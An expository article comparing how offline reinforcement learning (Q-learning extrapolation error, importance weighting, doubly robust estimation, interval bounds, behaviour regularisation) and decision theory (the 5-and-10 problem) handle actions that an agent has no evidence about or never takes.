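# How offline reinforcement learning and decision theory evaluate actions an agent never takes

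## Two ways an action can lack evidence

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Usually the agent tries something, observes the result and adjusts. In *offline* reinforcement learning, it cannot try anything and has to work out a good way of acting solely from a fixed record of what some other decision-maker did, such as a hospital's treatment logs or a shop's past prices. Decision theory, an older and more philosophical subject, studies which choice is rational given what an agent believes and wants.

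An agent that chooses for good reasons compares the action it takes with the ones it rejects, but it often has no experience of the rejected ones. In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset may contain no instance of an action. In decision theory, an agent may be certain that it will not take an action, which leaves "the expected result, given that I take it" undefined because the usual definition conditions on an event with probability zero. Both fields have remedies, but these problems are less similar than they seem.

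### An arm nobody has pulled

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. Someone has pulled the first arm 4,000 times, and it paid 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise. Nobody has pulled the second. A newcomer must decide which arm to pull using only this record. This is the unseen-arm problem, and it is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary of offline reinforcement learning.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each *state*, or situation. The slot machine has one state and two actions, so "always pull the first arm" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". The *dataset* lists the state, action, reward and next state for every step. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the dataset (here, "always pull the first arm"), and the *target policy* is the one we want to evaluate or learn. The *value* of an action is the expected total reward from taking it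 and then following a given policy. If the game ends after one pull, the value of an arm is its average payout. The 4,000 pulls of the first arm put its average payout within about 0.016 of one half, but the dataset has no pulls of the second arm, so that arm's average payout could be any number from 0 to 1.

*Coverage* is how well the dataset represents the actions and situations that a given policy would meet. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a minimal form of it: the behaviour policy must give positive probability to every action to which the target policy gives positive probability. The target policy "always pull the second arm" fails this test. The second arm is an *unsupported action*, meaning one that the behaviour policy takes with probability zero in that state, so a larger dataset from the same source would be no help. (A rare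 action can also be missing from a small dataset by bad luck. The learner, which sees only the dataset, may be unable to tell the difference.)

### Why a learner cannot leave the gap alone

It would be convenient to leave the second arm's value blank. Q-learning, the standard algorithm for learning values, has no room for blanks. It keeps a number Q(*s*, *a*) for each state *s* and action *a*. For each recorded step, in which action *a* in state *s* brought reward *r* and led to state *s′*, it adjusts that number:

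$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The maximum runs over every action available in *s′*, so computing it requires a value even for actions that never occur in the dataset.

In the simplest case, where the algorithm stores its estimates in a table, the estimate for a missing action stays at the initial value the programmer chose. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the best values for a slightly altered world, in which every missing action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial estimate. The 4,000 pulls therefore don't change the second arm's estimate. If that estimate starts at 0, the learner will always prefer the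 first arm, and if it starts at 1, the learner will always prefer the second.

Larger problems need a neural network instead of a table, and the network fills the gaps by generalising from similar states and actions. Fujimoto and colleagues use the term *extrapolation error* for the mistakes that result when the learner assigns unrealistic values to combinations of state and action that it has not seen. Some of these values are too high and others too low, but the errors don't cancel out because the learner takes the maximum over actions, which favours values that are too high.

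Suppose that *s′* offers eleven actions. The dataset covers one of them well, and it is worth 0.5. The other ten are unsupported and each is truly worth 0.4, so the right choice is the recorded action. The network's estimate for each unsupported action has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the learner acts on the largest. The largest of ten such estimates lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, at about 0.71, and at least one of the ten exceeds 0.5 about 97.5% of the time. With a hundred unsupported actions, the largest estimate would average 0.9.

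The update rule then copies this error backwards. Let *s* be an earlier state with two well-recorded actions. The first gives a reward of 0.55 and ends the episode. The second gives no immediate reward and leads to *s′*. With γ = 0.9, the second action is truly worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the first is better. But Q-learning uses 0.71 instead of 0.5 as the value of *s′*, so it values the second action at 0.64. The learner therefore goes to *s′*, takes one of the unsupported actions there and collects a discounted 0.36. The dataset may contain thousands of examples of the second action at *s*, but adding more would not help, because each update uses the same inflated value for *s′*. A state one step before *s* is then valued at 0.57 instead of 0.50, and the error continues back to the start of the episode.

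*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the damage to two operations: maximising, which picks out the largest overestimate, and bootstrapping (computing one estimate from another), which spreads it to other estimates. An agent that can act corrects the error fairly easily by trying the overrated action, receiving 0.4 and lowering its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates may even help such an agent by prompting it to explore. An offline agent cannot make this correction, and neural networks can make the errors worse. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a loop that arises because a network's output varies smoothly. When training raises the value of one action, it can also raise an already inflated value nearby, which feeds into the next round of updates.

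Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same growing record, but only one of them chose the actions that went into it. The other agent did worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. In another experiment, an agent learned from a record of a million steps by a trained expert. It soon drifted towards actions the expert did not take, and it never learned the task. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) suggests that learners drift towards extreme actions. The actions in its recorded data averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, while the actions with the highest learned values were almost always at the edge of the permitted range.

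A simulation by Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, measures how much the error can reduce earnings. A retailer has 30 units of perishable stock, 20 periods in which to sell them and a record of 500 earlier selling seasons. Fitted Q-iteration, which amounts to Q-learning by repeated regression on a fixed dataset, earned 24.7% of the optimum, while imitating the recorded prices earned 96.8%. The gap is this large partly because the recorded pricing was already close to optimal and Rawat deliberately left out a stabilising device that reduces the error without removing it.

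Estimates for missing actions can also be too low, and the harm is then harder to notice. Rawat's second example concerns when to replace an engine. The log contains 40 examples of each of three state-action combinations, but none of replacing the engine at high mileage, where replacement is the right choice. Replacing it there has a true value of 4.31, but fitted Q-iteration estimated 0 because the regression pulls any coefficient without data towards zero. It estimated 2.0 for keeping the old engine, so the learner would keep it.

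### A ten-dollar bill the agent will not take

In decision theory, the main worry is also a falsely low estimate that keeps the agent from choosing the better option, though the error arises differently.

Write *u* for the utility of an outcome, which is a number measuring how much the agent wants it. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. With *k* ranging over the possible background facts that the action cannot influence, the agent maximises one of these two sums:

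$$\text{EDT:}\quad \sum_u u\,P(u\mid a)$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \sum_k P(k)\sum_u u\,P(u\mid k,a)$$

The second is Brian Skyrms's version, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that the two rules differ only in how the agent weighs the background facts. An EDT agent treats its action as evidence about those facts, and a CDT agent does not. The paper's example is a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and is evidence of having the parasite, but it does not cause infection. EDT recommends leaving the kitten alone, and CDT recommends petting it.

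Both formulas contain probabilities conditional on the action. The standard definition of such a probability is a ratio:

$$P(u\mid a)=\frac{P(u\text{ and }a)}{P(a)}$$

If the agent is certain that it will not take action *a*, then P(*a*) = 0. The numerator is also zero, because "*u* and *a*" cannot be more probable than *a* alone, so the result is 0/0, which is undefined. Textbooks therefore attach the condition P(*a*) > 0 to the definition, and Everitt and colleagues require their agents to give every action some positive probability. The term P(*u* | *k*, *a*) in the CDT formula is undefined for the same reason, unless the agent's causal model supplies the results of each action directly instead of deriving them from the agent's overall beliefs.

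When P(*a*) is zero, the ratio P(*u* and *a*) / P(*a*) is 0/0, which can be read in two ways. On the usual reading, the conditional probability does not exist, and EDT cannot evaluate the action. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) argues instead that conditional probability is the more basic notion and that the ratio constrains it only when P(*a*) is above zero. In one of the paper's examples, quantum mechanics gives a probability of one half for finding a particle spin-up given a certain measurement, but does not give any probability for the physicist's decision to measure. On this reading, an agent can have a belief about what would follow from an action it is sure it will not take. But the ratio no longer restricts that belief, because P(*u* and *a*) = P(*u* | *a*) × P(*a*) becomes 0 = *x* × 0, which every *x* satisfies.

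In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Because it is certain that it will take the five, its estimate for the ten is unconstrained, and it may believe that taking the ten would leave it with nothing. If so, it takes the five and receives five dollars, as it predicted. It never takes the ten, so no observation contradicts that belief, however many times it faces the choice.

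Setting ties aside, an agent can be correctly certain that it will take the five only if it wrongly expects to get less than five dollars from taking the ten. If it expected more than five dollars, it would take the ten, and its certainty about taking the five would be mistaken.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. Any sufficiently accurate description of that world, including the agent, gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take. Accurate self-knowledge is therefore enough to make the agent certain of its own action. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) adds a point, credited to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, that an EDT agent with extreme enough beliefs about its own choice can end up taking any action, whatever it knows about the world.

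*Embedded Agency* (2019) presents a version of the problem without probabilities. The agent is a program that searches for proofs about itself and its environment, a second program that pays 10 if the agent outputs 10 and 5 if it outputs 5. The agent outputs 5 if it finds a proof that doing so earns more money than outputting 10. Otherwise it outputs 10. Given enough time to search, the agent always outputs 5, even though outputting 10 pays more.

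The argument relies on Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5 it gets 5, and if it outputs 10 it gets 0". Suppose S is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and outputs 5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because in formal logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, and "the agent outputs 10" is false. Hence, if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, and the agent outputs 5. As with the zero denominator above, the problem arises because the agent never takes the other action.

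Absurd beliefs about rejected actions can be harmless. *Embedded Agency* describes a person who knows she will take the ten. Asked what would happen if she took the five, she might answer that she would have to be blind, but she still takes the ten. Such beliefs cause harm only when the person is certain she will take the worse option.

### Missing facts and undefined probabilities

Both problems lead to the fraction 0/0. The obvious estimate of how often an arm pays is the number of payouts divided by the number of pulls, and the log contains zero of each for the unseen arm. The EDT agent's estimate for the ten-dollar bill is also 0/0, but its zeros are the agent's degrees of belief about its own conduct rather than counts of logged events.

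In the unseen-arm problem, the data don't include the second arm's payout rate, a fact about the world that anyone could roughly estimate by pulling the arm a few hundred times. The learner's beliefs about its own future choices are irrelevant. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent can lack evidence about an action even when it knows all the relevant facts about the world. The proof-searching agent has the complete source code of its surroundings, which is a few lines long and plainly pays 10 for an output of 10. An EDT agent could know just as much about the bills, but P(*u* | *a*) would still be undefined if the agent were certain it would not take action *a*. Such an action is called a *zero-probability action*, as opposed to an unsupported one.

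Either condition can occur without the other. An agent that is undecided about the unseen arm might give probability 0.3 to pulling it. If it regards every payout rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its probability of pulling the arm and getting paid is 0.15, so its probability of getting paid given that it pulls is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. That conditional probability is well defined, though it rests on an assumption and not on any observed pulls. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent could have a log of a million strangers who took the ten and received ten dollars each. As long as the agent stays certain that it will take the five, the denominator is still zero and the conditional probability is undefined, despite all that data. An agent that is certain it will never pull the unseen arm has both problems.

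## Importance weighting and the actions it cannot score

Importance weighting estimates the value of a whole target policy directly from the recorded rewards, without needing a value for every action as Q-learning does. It gives more weight to records of actions that the target policy takes more often than the behaviour policy did. With good coverage, the estimate is right on average and needs no model of the world. But an action the behaviour policy never takes still gets a number, which depends on the programmer's choice of reward scale.

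### The estimator and its proof

Take a problem with one state and one action per episode. The behaviour policy takes action *a* with probability β(*a*), the target policy takes it with probability π(*a*), and its average reward is *q*(*a*). From *n* records, each with an action *aᵢ* and a reward *rᵢ*, the estimate of the target policy's value is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\beta(a_i)}\,r_i$$

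The ratio π/β is the *importance weight*. If the target policy takes an action three times as often as the behaviour policy, each record of that action counts three times.

To prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, take the expected contribution of a single record. Action *a* turns up with probability β(*a*), so the sum covers only actions for which β(*a*) is above zero:

$$\begin{aligned}
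E[\hat V] &= \sum_{a:\,\beta(a)>0}\beta(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}\,q(a)\\
&= \sum_{a:\,\beta(a)>0}\pi(a)\,q(a)\\
&= \sum_{a}\pi(a)\,q(a) \qquad \text{(needs } \beta(a)>0 \text{ wherever } \pi(a)>0)
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the true value of the target policy, and only the step to that line needs coverage. Without coverage, the calculation stops at the second line, which leaves out the unsupported actions. The proof also assumes that an action's average reward in the log is what it would earn if chosen deliberately. This can fail when something unrecorded influenced both the choice and the reward. With many states, the same argument holds in each one.

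Suppose the behaviour policy takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the target policy takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean reward is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. Each record of A then has a weight of about 0.56, and each record of B has a weight of 3. The estimate averages 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.49, but the true value is 0.49 + 0.2 × *q*(C), where *q*(C) is the mean reward for C. The estimate is therefore correct on average only if *q*(C) is zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true value could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.69.

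Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that, in general, the estimate falls short by exactly the expected reward that the target policy would collect from unsupported actions. More data would not remove this shortfall. If each reward is 0 or 1, the standard error with a million records would be about 0.0008, so the usual confidence interval would be a narrow band around 0.49, but the true value could still be 0.69.

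The effect of counting C as zero also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, doesn't change which policy is better, but the estimate becomes 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.31, or 0.69 on the old scale. The method now treats C as the best possible action instead of the worst, because zero has become the highest reward.

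A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the total weight instead of the number of records. The average weight here is 0.8, so the estimate becomes 0.49 / 0.8, or about 0.61. Adding a constant to every reward no longer distorts the result, but the result is now accurate only if C is as good as the weighted average of A and B. In this example, the estimate is the exact value of a different policy, one that never takes C and chooses A and B in the ratio 5 to 3.

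Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected importance weight equals 1 minus the target policy's total probability of taking unsupported actions. An average weight of 0.8 therefore indicates that about 20% of the target policy's choices are unsupported, even if nobody has listed which actions those are.

### Rare actions and long episodes

A behaviour probability just above zero is enough for the proof, but it can make the estimate vary widely from one log to another. Suppose the behaviour policy takes some action with probability 0.01, the target policy takes it with probability 0.5, and the action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its weight is 50, and it contributes 0.25 to the target policy's true value. A log of 100 records has a 61% chance of containing no rewarded instance of the action, in which case the action adds 0 to the estimate. There is a 30% chance of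 exactly one rewarded instance, which adds 0.5, and a 9% chance of more. The average contribution is 0.25, but no single log of that size can produce that value. The standard error is 0.35, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 124,000 records.

The usual response is *clipping*, which caps the weights. With a cap of 10, the action adds 0.05 on average instead of 0.25. For 100 records, the cap reduces the standard error from 0.35 to 0.07 and the typical error (the root mean square) from 0.35 to 0.21. For 10,000 records, it raises the typical error from 0.035 to 0.20. In a simulation in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025), every method got worse as the smallest behaviour probability shrank, and clipping was most useful at moderate levels.

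Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) show in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that leaving a rare action out of the log can even reduce the total error, because variance grows without limit as the behaviour probability approaches zero while bias does not. In the example above, omitting the action gives an error of 0.25, compared with 0.35 for including it in a log of 100 records. This advantage disappears with more data, because variance shrinks as the log grows and bias does not. Douglas and colleagues also warn against minimising the error blindly. A log containing only actions that the target policy never takes always gives an estimate of zero. That estimate has no variance, so its total error can be lower than that of a noisy but informative estimate, even though it contains no information about the target policy.

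Clipping does nothing for C, which has no records and therefore no weights to cap. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of the problem across several sciences, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call it a common mistake to treat missing coverage as merely high variance.

In an episode with many steps, the estimator multiplies the weights of all the steps. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, in which the behaviour policy chooses at random and the target policy is deterministic. Each step has a weight of 2 if the recorded action matches the target policy's and 0 if it doesn't. Over 20 steps, only about one episode in a million has a weight above zero, and that weight is about a million. Yet the problem is easy, since a modest log would show the reward for each action. Importance weighting makes it hard by comparing whole sequences of actions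 and ignoring that they all pass through the same state. Some newer methods instead weight each combination of state and action by how often the target policy reaches it relative to the behaviour policy. This stops the weights from growing with the length of the episode, but the log must still cover those combinations.

Gaps in coverage also compound. If the target policy takes C with probability 0.2 at every step, only 11% of its ten-step episodes avoid C. The overlap between the two policies' possible episodes shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. Some overlap remains, as in this example, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they state that a single gap of this kind leaves none at all.

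### Doubly robust estimation

*Doubly robust* estimation combines importance weights with a model, usually a regression fitted to the log, that predicts an average reward *q̂*(*a*) for each action:

$$\hat V_{DR}=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat q(a)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\beta(a_i)}\bigl(r_i-\hat q(a_i)\bigr)$$

The first term is the model's prediction for the target policy, and the second uses the recorded rewards to correct it. For a supported action, the corrections average π(*a*)(*q*(*a*) − *q̂*(*a*)), which cancels the model's error. A good model still helps, because a weight of 50 then multiplies a small error instead of a full reward. With full coverage, the estimate is reliable if either the behaviour probabilities or the model's predictions are correct, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust.

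The doubly robust estimate never corrects the model's prediction for C, because C never appears in the log. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.9 for C, which gives 0.66 for the target policy. The records lower A's part by 0.05 and raise B's by 0.06, so the estimate averages 0.67. Of this, 0.49 comes from the data and 0.18 comes from the model's guess about C. A model that predicted 0.1 for C would have given 0.51, and the log has no records that could show which model was right. Tamano (2025) notes in *DOLCE* that the bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the model's error on unsupported actions, such as C.

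### Three remedies compared

These errors matter most when a learner uses the estimates to choose a policy. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1, and a bad one is worth −0.7 and takes unsupported actions 60% of the time. Importance weighting scores those actions as 0, the highest possible reward, which can raise the bad policy's estimate to −0.1. Sachdeva and colleagues use this example to show that a learner may pick the bad policy even with unlimited data.

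They compare three remedies for *contextual bandits*, which are problems with one state, one action and one reward per episode:

- **Restrict the actions.** The learner sets the probability of every unsupported action to zero and scales up the rest. This removes the bias, but it rules out an unsupported action even when the log shows it doing well in very similar states.
- **Extrapolate the rewards.** The learner fills in a reward for each unsupported action, either the lowest possible reward or the prediction of a regression. Doubly robust estimation belongs here too.
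- **Restrict the policies.** The learner considers only policies whose total probability of taking unsupported actions is below some limit, which it can check using the average weight. In practice, this means adding a constant to every recorded reward. A policy collects the constant only on supported actions, so a larger constant discourages the others.

For the experiments, the team turned two datasets into bandit problems. CIFAR10 contains images in ten categories, and the action is to guess an image's category. The other dataset records credit-card fraud. The team used neural networks as behaviour policies and created gaps by setting every action probability below 0.01 to zero.

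Plain importance weighting got worse as the share of unsupported actions grew, and it did much worse when rewards were shifted from the range 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0. Restricting the actions also did poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. Filling in missing rewards by regression tended to work better than filling in the lowest reward. Restricting the policies and doubly robust estimation did well on both datasets. On the image task, policy restriction was 88.4% accurate with 43% of actions unsupported and 84.7% accurate with 81% unsupported.

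The team then weakened the regression by hiding some of its input features. Doubly robust estimation performed much worse, while policy restriction, which uses no regression, was unaffected. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore recommend policy restriction, especially when the model might be wrong. Their advice helps with choosing a policy, but limiting how often the learner may take C does not show how much C is worth.

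### Looking for coverage elsewhere

Some recent methods recover an estimate by using another source of variation in the log. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, consider a website that always shows a given kind of user the same ranked list. With three items, five of the six possible rankings are unsupported. But users click on different items in the list, so the method replaces the probability of showing a ranking with the probability that a user clicks an item. The estimate is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new policy also had some chance of a click under the old one, and if an item's reward after a click doesn't depend on the rest of the list. A model has to predict how often users would click an item in rankings the site never showed them, so some extrapolation remains.

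Tamano uses earlier states instead. Suppose a guideline forbids a drug for patients whose blood pressure is high today. Among patients who had high blood pressure last month, some have since improved and received the drug. The method calculates weights from last month's reading, because both giving and withholding the drug occur among patients with the same earlier reading. It is unbiased if, among patients with the same earlier reading and the same treatment, the reward model's error does not vary with today's reading. We cannot confirm that condition from the log alone, because it covers patients who never receive the drug.

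Neither approach helps with an action that has no records in any state, such as the unseen arm. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) separates these completely new actions from the more familiar case of actions that are missing only in some states.

### Reporting an interval

The alternative to guessing a number for C is to report every value that the data allow. If *m* is the target policy's total probability of taking unsupported actions, and rewards lie between ℓ and *u*, then

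$$\sum_{a:\,\beta(a)>0}\pi(a)q(a)+\ell m\;\le\; V(\pi)\;\le\sum_{a:\,\beta(a)>0}\pi(a)q(a)+um$$

In the running example, this is the interval from 0.49 to 0.69. Statisticians call such limits *partial identification bounds*, and this version follows work by the economist Charles Manski. More records make the estimates of the two ends more precise but do not narrow the gap between them. In the unseen-arm problem, a policy that chooses between the arms by coin toss is worth between 0.25 and 0.75.

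Narrowing the interval requires an assumption. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap*, assume that an action's average reward changes gradually from one state to another, by at most *L* times the distance between them. Suppose doctors never give a treatment to patients over 70, and its average result at age 70 is 0.6. If the average can change by at most 0.01 per year of age, it lies between 0.55 and 0.65 at age 75 and between 0.50 and 0.70 at age 80. In general, the lower limit for an unsupported state *x* is

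$$\max_{x'\ \text{supported}}\bigl[\mu(x')-L\,d(x,x')\bigr]$$

where μ(*x′*) is the action's average reward in a supported state *x′* and *d* is the distance. The upper limit takes the smallest value of μ(*x′*) + *L d*(*x*, *x′*). Other unsupported states never tighten these limits, because going through one of them is never shorter than going directly. The calculation is therefore quick, and Khan and colleagues prove that no method could give narrower limits from the same assumption.

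They tested it on visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose its featured articles at random. They discarded some visits to simulate a behaviour policy that never showed certain articles to certain users, then evaluated policies that did. With *L* = 1, the intervals were 74% to 92% narrower than those based only on the range of possible rewards. The regression alone overestimated the policies' values. For the larger values of *L*, the intervals consistently overlapped with the estimates from the random data, though often only slightly.

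*L* is difficult to choose. On a second dataset with 10,000 records, intervals based on *L* = 1 never contained the true value because the assumption contradicted the recorded outcomes. With *L* = 5 they contained it, to within 0.01, in 98.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% with no smoothness assumption. The data can therefore be used to detect an *L* that is too small for the supported states, but not to confirm that the same *L* holds for the unsupported ones. Assuming smoothness across states also does not help evaluate the unseen arm, which has no supported state to extrapolate from.

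An interval can also be the better answer for actions that are merely rare. Khan and colleagues suggested treating very small behaviour probabilities as zero but left open where to set the cut-off. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) addresses this for the average effect of a treatment, with outcomes between 0 and 1. The width of its interval equals the share of people who almost never or almost always receive the treatment. The paper also gives a statistical procedure for trying many cut-offs and reporting the narrowest interval without overstating its reliability. In the earlier example with a weight of 50, treating the rare action as unsupported gives an interval 0.5 wide. With 100 records, importance weighting gives an interval about 1.4 wide (two standard errors either way), which is wider than the whole range of possible rewards. With 10,000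 records, that width falls to 0.14, and weighting is clearly better.

In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) advises practitioners to report intervals when coverage is poor and to delay deploying a new policy until they have more data. As an account of belief, this is quite restrictive, because the log supports the belief that C's reward is between 0 and 1 but gives no reason to think 0.5 more likely than 0.1. A more specific belief has to come from a source outside the log, such as a model or a smoothness assumption.

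Even so, an interval is sometimes enough to decide between two options. Always taking B is worth 0.8, more than the target policy's 0.49 to 0.69, whatever C's reward is. Always taking A is worth 0.5, which lies inside that interval, so the log isn't enough to tell whether it beats the target policy. The unseen-arm problem is undecided in the same way, so the agent needs a further rule to choose between the arms, such as judging each by its worst case.

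## Behaviour regularisation, or staying close to recorded choices

*Behaviour regularisation* trains a policy for high value while penalising or forbidding departures from the behaviour policy. The agent then does not need to know the reward of an unseen action, because it will not take that action.

Fujimoto and colleagues give the clearest justification. Suppose the world is deterministic, so that one record of an action shows what it always does. They prove that Q-learning on a dataset gives a policy its exact value under every possible reward function if, and only if, the policy never leaves the recorded combinations of state and action. They then change Q-learning so that the maximum covers recorded actions only:

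$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'\ \text{recorded in}\ s'} Q(s',a')\Bigr)$$

In a deterministic world, this learner does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state, provided the dataset doesn't break off partway through an episode. In the earlier example with ten unsupported actions, it would value *s′* at 0.5 instead of 0.71 and so choose the correct action one step earlier. The guarantee is weaker when outcomes are random, because a single recorded outcome may be misleading.

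The restriction does no harm in that example, because each of the ten actions was worth only 0.4. If one of them had been worth 0.9, the learner would have missed it.

### Why zero stays zero

Most methods use a penalty instead of a ban. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the importance weight over the new policy's own choices. In a single state, the learner maximises

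$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add a multiplier μ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to π(*a*) to zero:

$$q(a)-\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}+1\right)-\mu=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(a)=\frac{\beta(a)\,e^{q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(value/λ).

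If λ is 0.1 and an action is worth 0.5 more than every alternative, its old probability is multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, before rescaling. An action that the behaviour policy took with probability 0.001 rises to about 0.13. With λ at 0.05, it would rise to 0.96. But if the old probability is zero, the new one is also zero, regardless of λ or the action's value. An agent that believes the unseen arm always gives a reward will therefore behave the same as one that believes it never does, because the method makes beliefs about that arm irrelevant to the choice without supplying one.

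### What counts as close

The simplest method copies the behaviour policy's choices. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an algorithm for agents that can experiment, and added one term to the objective for its policy:

$$w\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2$$

Here *a* is the recorded action, π(*s*) is the action the policy chooses, and *w* sets the weight of value relative to imitation. The resulting method, TD3+BC (BC stands for "behaviour cloning", or imitation), matched the best offline methods then available in less than half the computing time. However, the squared distance pulls the policy toward the average of the recorded actions, so if half the drivers in a log swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the imitation term favours driving straight into it.

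Copying probabilities also sacrifices reward when the behaviour policy is poor but varied. Suppose it chooses evenly among ten actions, of which one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, and the log covers all ten well. A KL penalty with λ = 1 raises the good action's probability only from 0.10 to 0.23, even though the data clearly show that it is best. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, therefore constrain only the *support*, meaning the set of actions the policy may take. Their ideal learner avoids any action whose behaviour probability is below a threshold and distributes probability freely among the rest. A lower threshold allows more good policies but also more badly estimated actions. Their algorithm, BEAR, can only approximate this rule because it has samples of the behaviour policy's actions, not their probabilities.

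BCQ, the neural-network version of Fujimoto and colleagues' restricted Q-learning, trains a model to generate actions like those in the dataset. It draws several candidates for the current state, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ is imitation if it draws one candidate and makes no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the candidates and adjustments become unlimited. Kumar and colleagues object that in practice BCQ stays close to the behaviour policy's probabilities, not just within its support. BCQ can fit either description, depending on the number of candidates. An action that the behaviour policy takes 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of appearing among ten candidates and a 63% chance among a hundred.

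In the paper that introduced it, BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, including one where an expert's log contained 30% random actions. Kumar and colleagues found it much less useful on data from mediocre policies, where BEAR did better. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that when one policy had produced all the data, the existing offline methods did not outperform that policy.

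Both algorithms still use a network to estimate the value of actions that may not be in the dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids this during value learning. It uses *expectile regression* to estimate the value of the best recorded action in a state without computing a maximum. Ordinary regression finds the number *m* with the smallest average squared error, which is the mean. Expectile regression weights the squared error by τ when the observed value is above *m* and by 1 − τ when it is below. When τ is 0.5, the result is the mean, and as τ approaches 1, the result approaches the largest value in the data.

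Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 0 and 1. The best *m* satisfies τ(1 − *m*) = (1 − τ)*m*, so *m* = τ, and τ = 0.9 gives an estimate of 0.9. If the better action makes up only 1% of the records, the same τ gives 0.08. A rare good action therefore has little effect on the estimate unless τ is very close to 1, and an action with no records has no effect at any τ.

High values can also come from luck, and an expectile over everything that followed an action would credit the action with its luckiest outcome. Implicit Q-learning therefore keeps two estimates. V(*s*) is an expectile over the recorded actions in a state, and Q(*s*, *a*) is an ordinary average of *r* + γV(*s′*) over what happened next. Once these converge, the learner learns its policy by imitating the dataset, weighting each recorded action by exp((Q − V)/λ). This is the formula for the KL-penalised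 policy, so the constraint still shapes the final policy, but it no longer affects the value estimates.

### How these methods stand now

Kostrikov and colleagues reported the best results at the time on D4RL, then the standard collection of offline tasks. Their margin was largest in mazes where no recorded route is good and the learner has to join parts of several routes. According to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026), researchers had saturated D4RL by 2024, and many have moved to a harder collection called OGBench.

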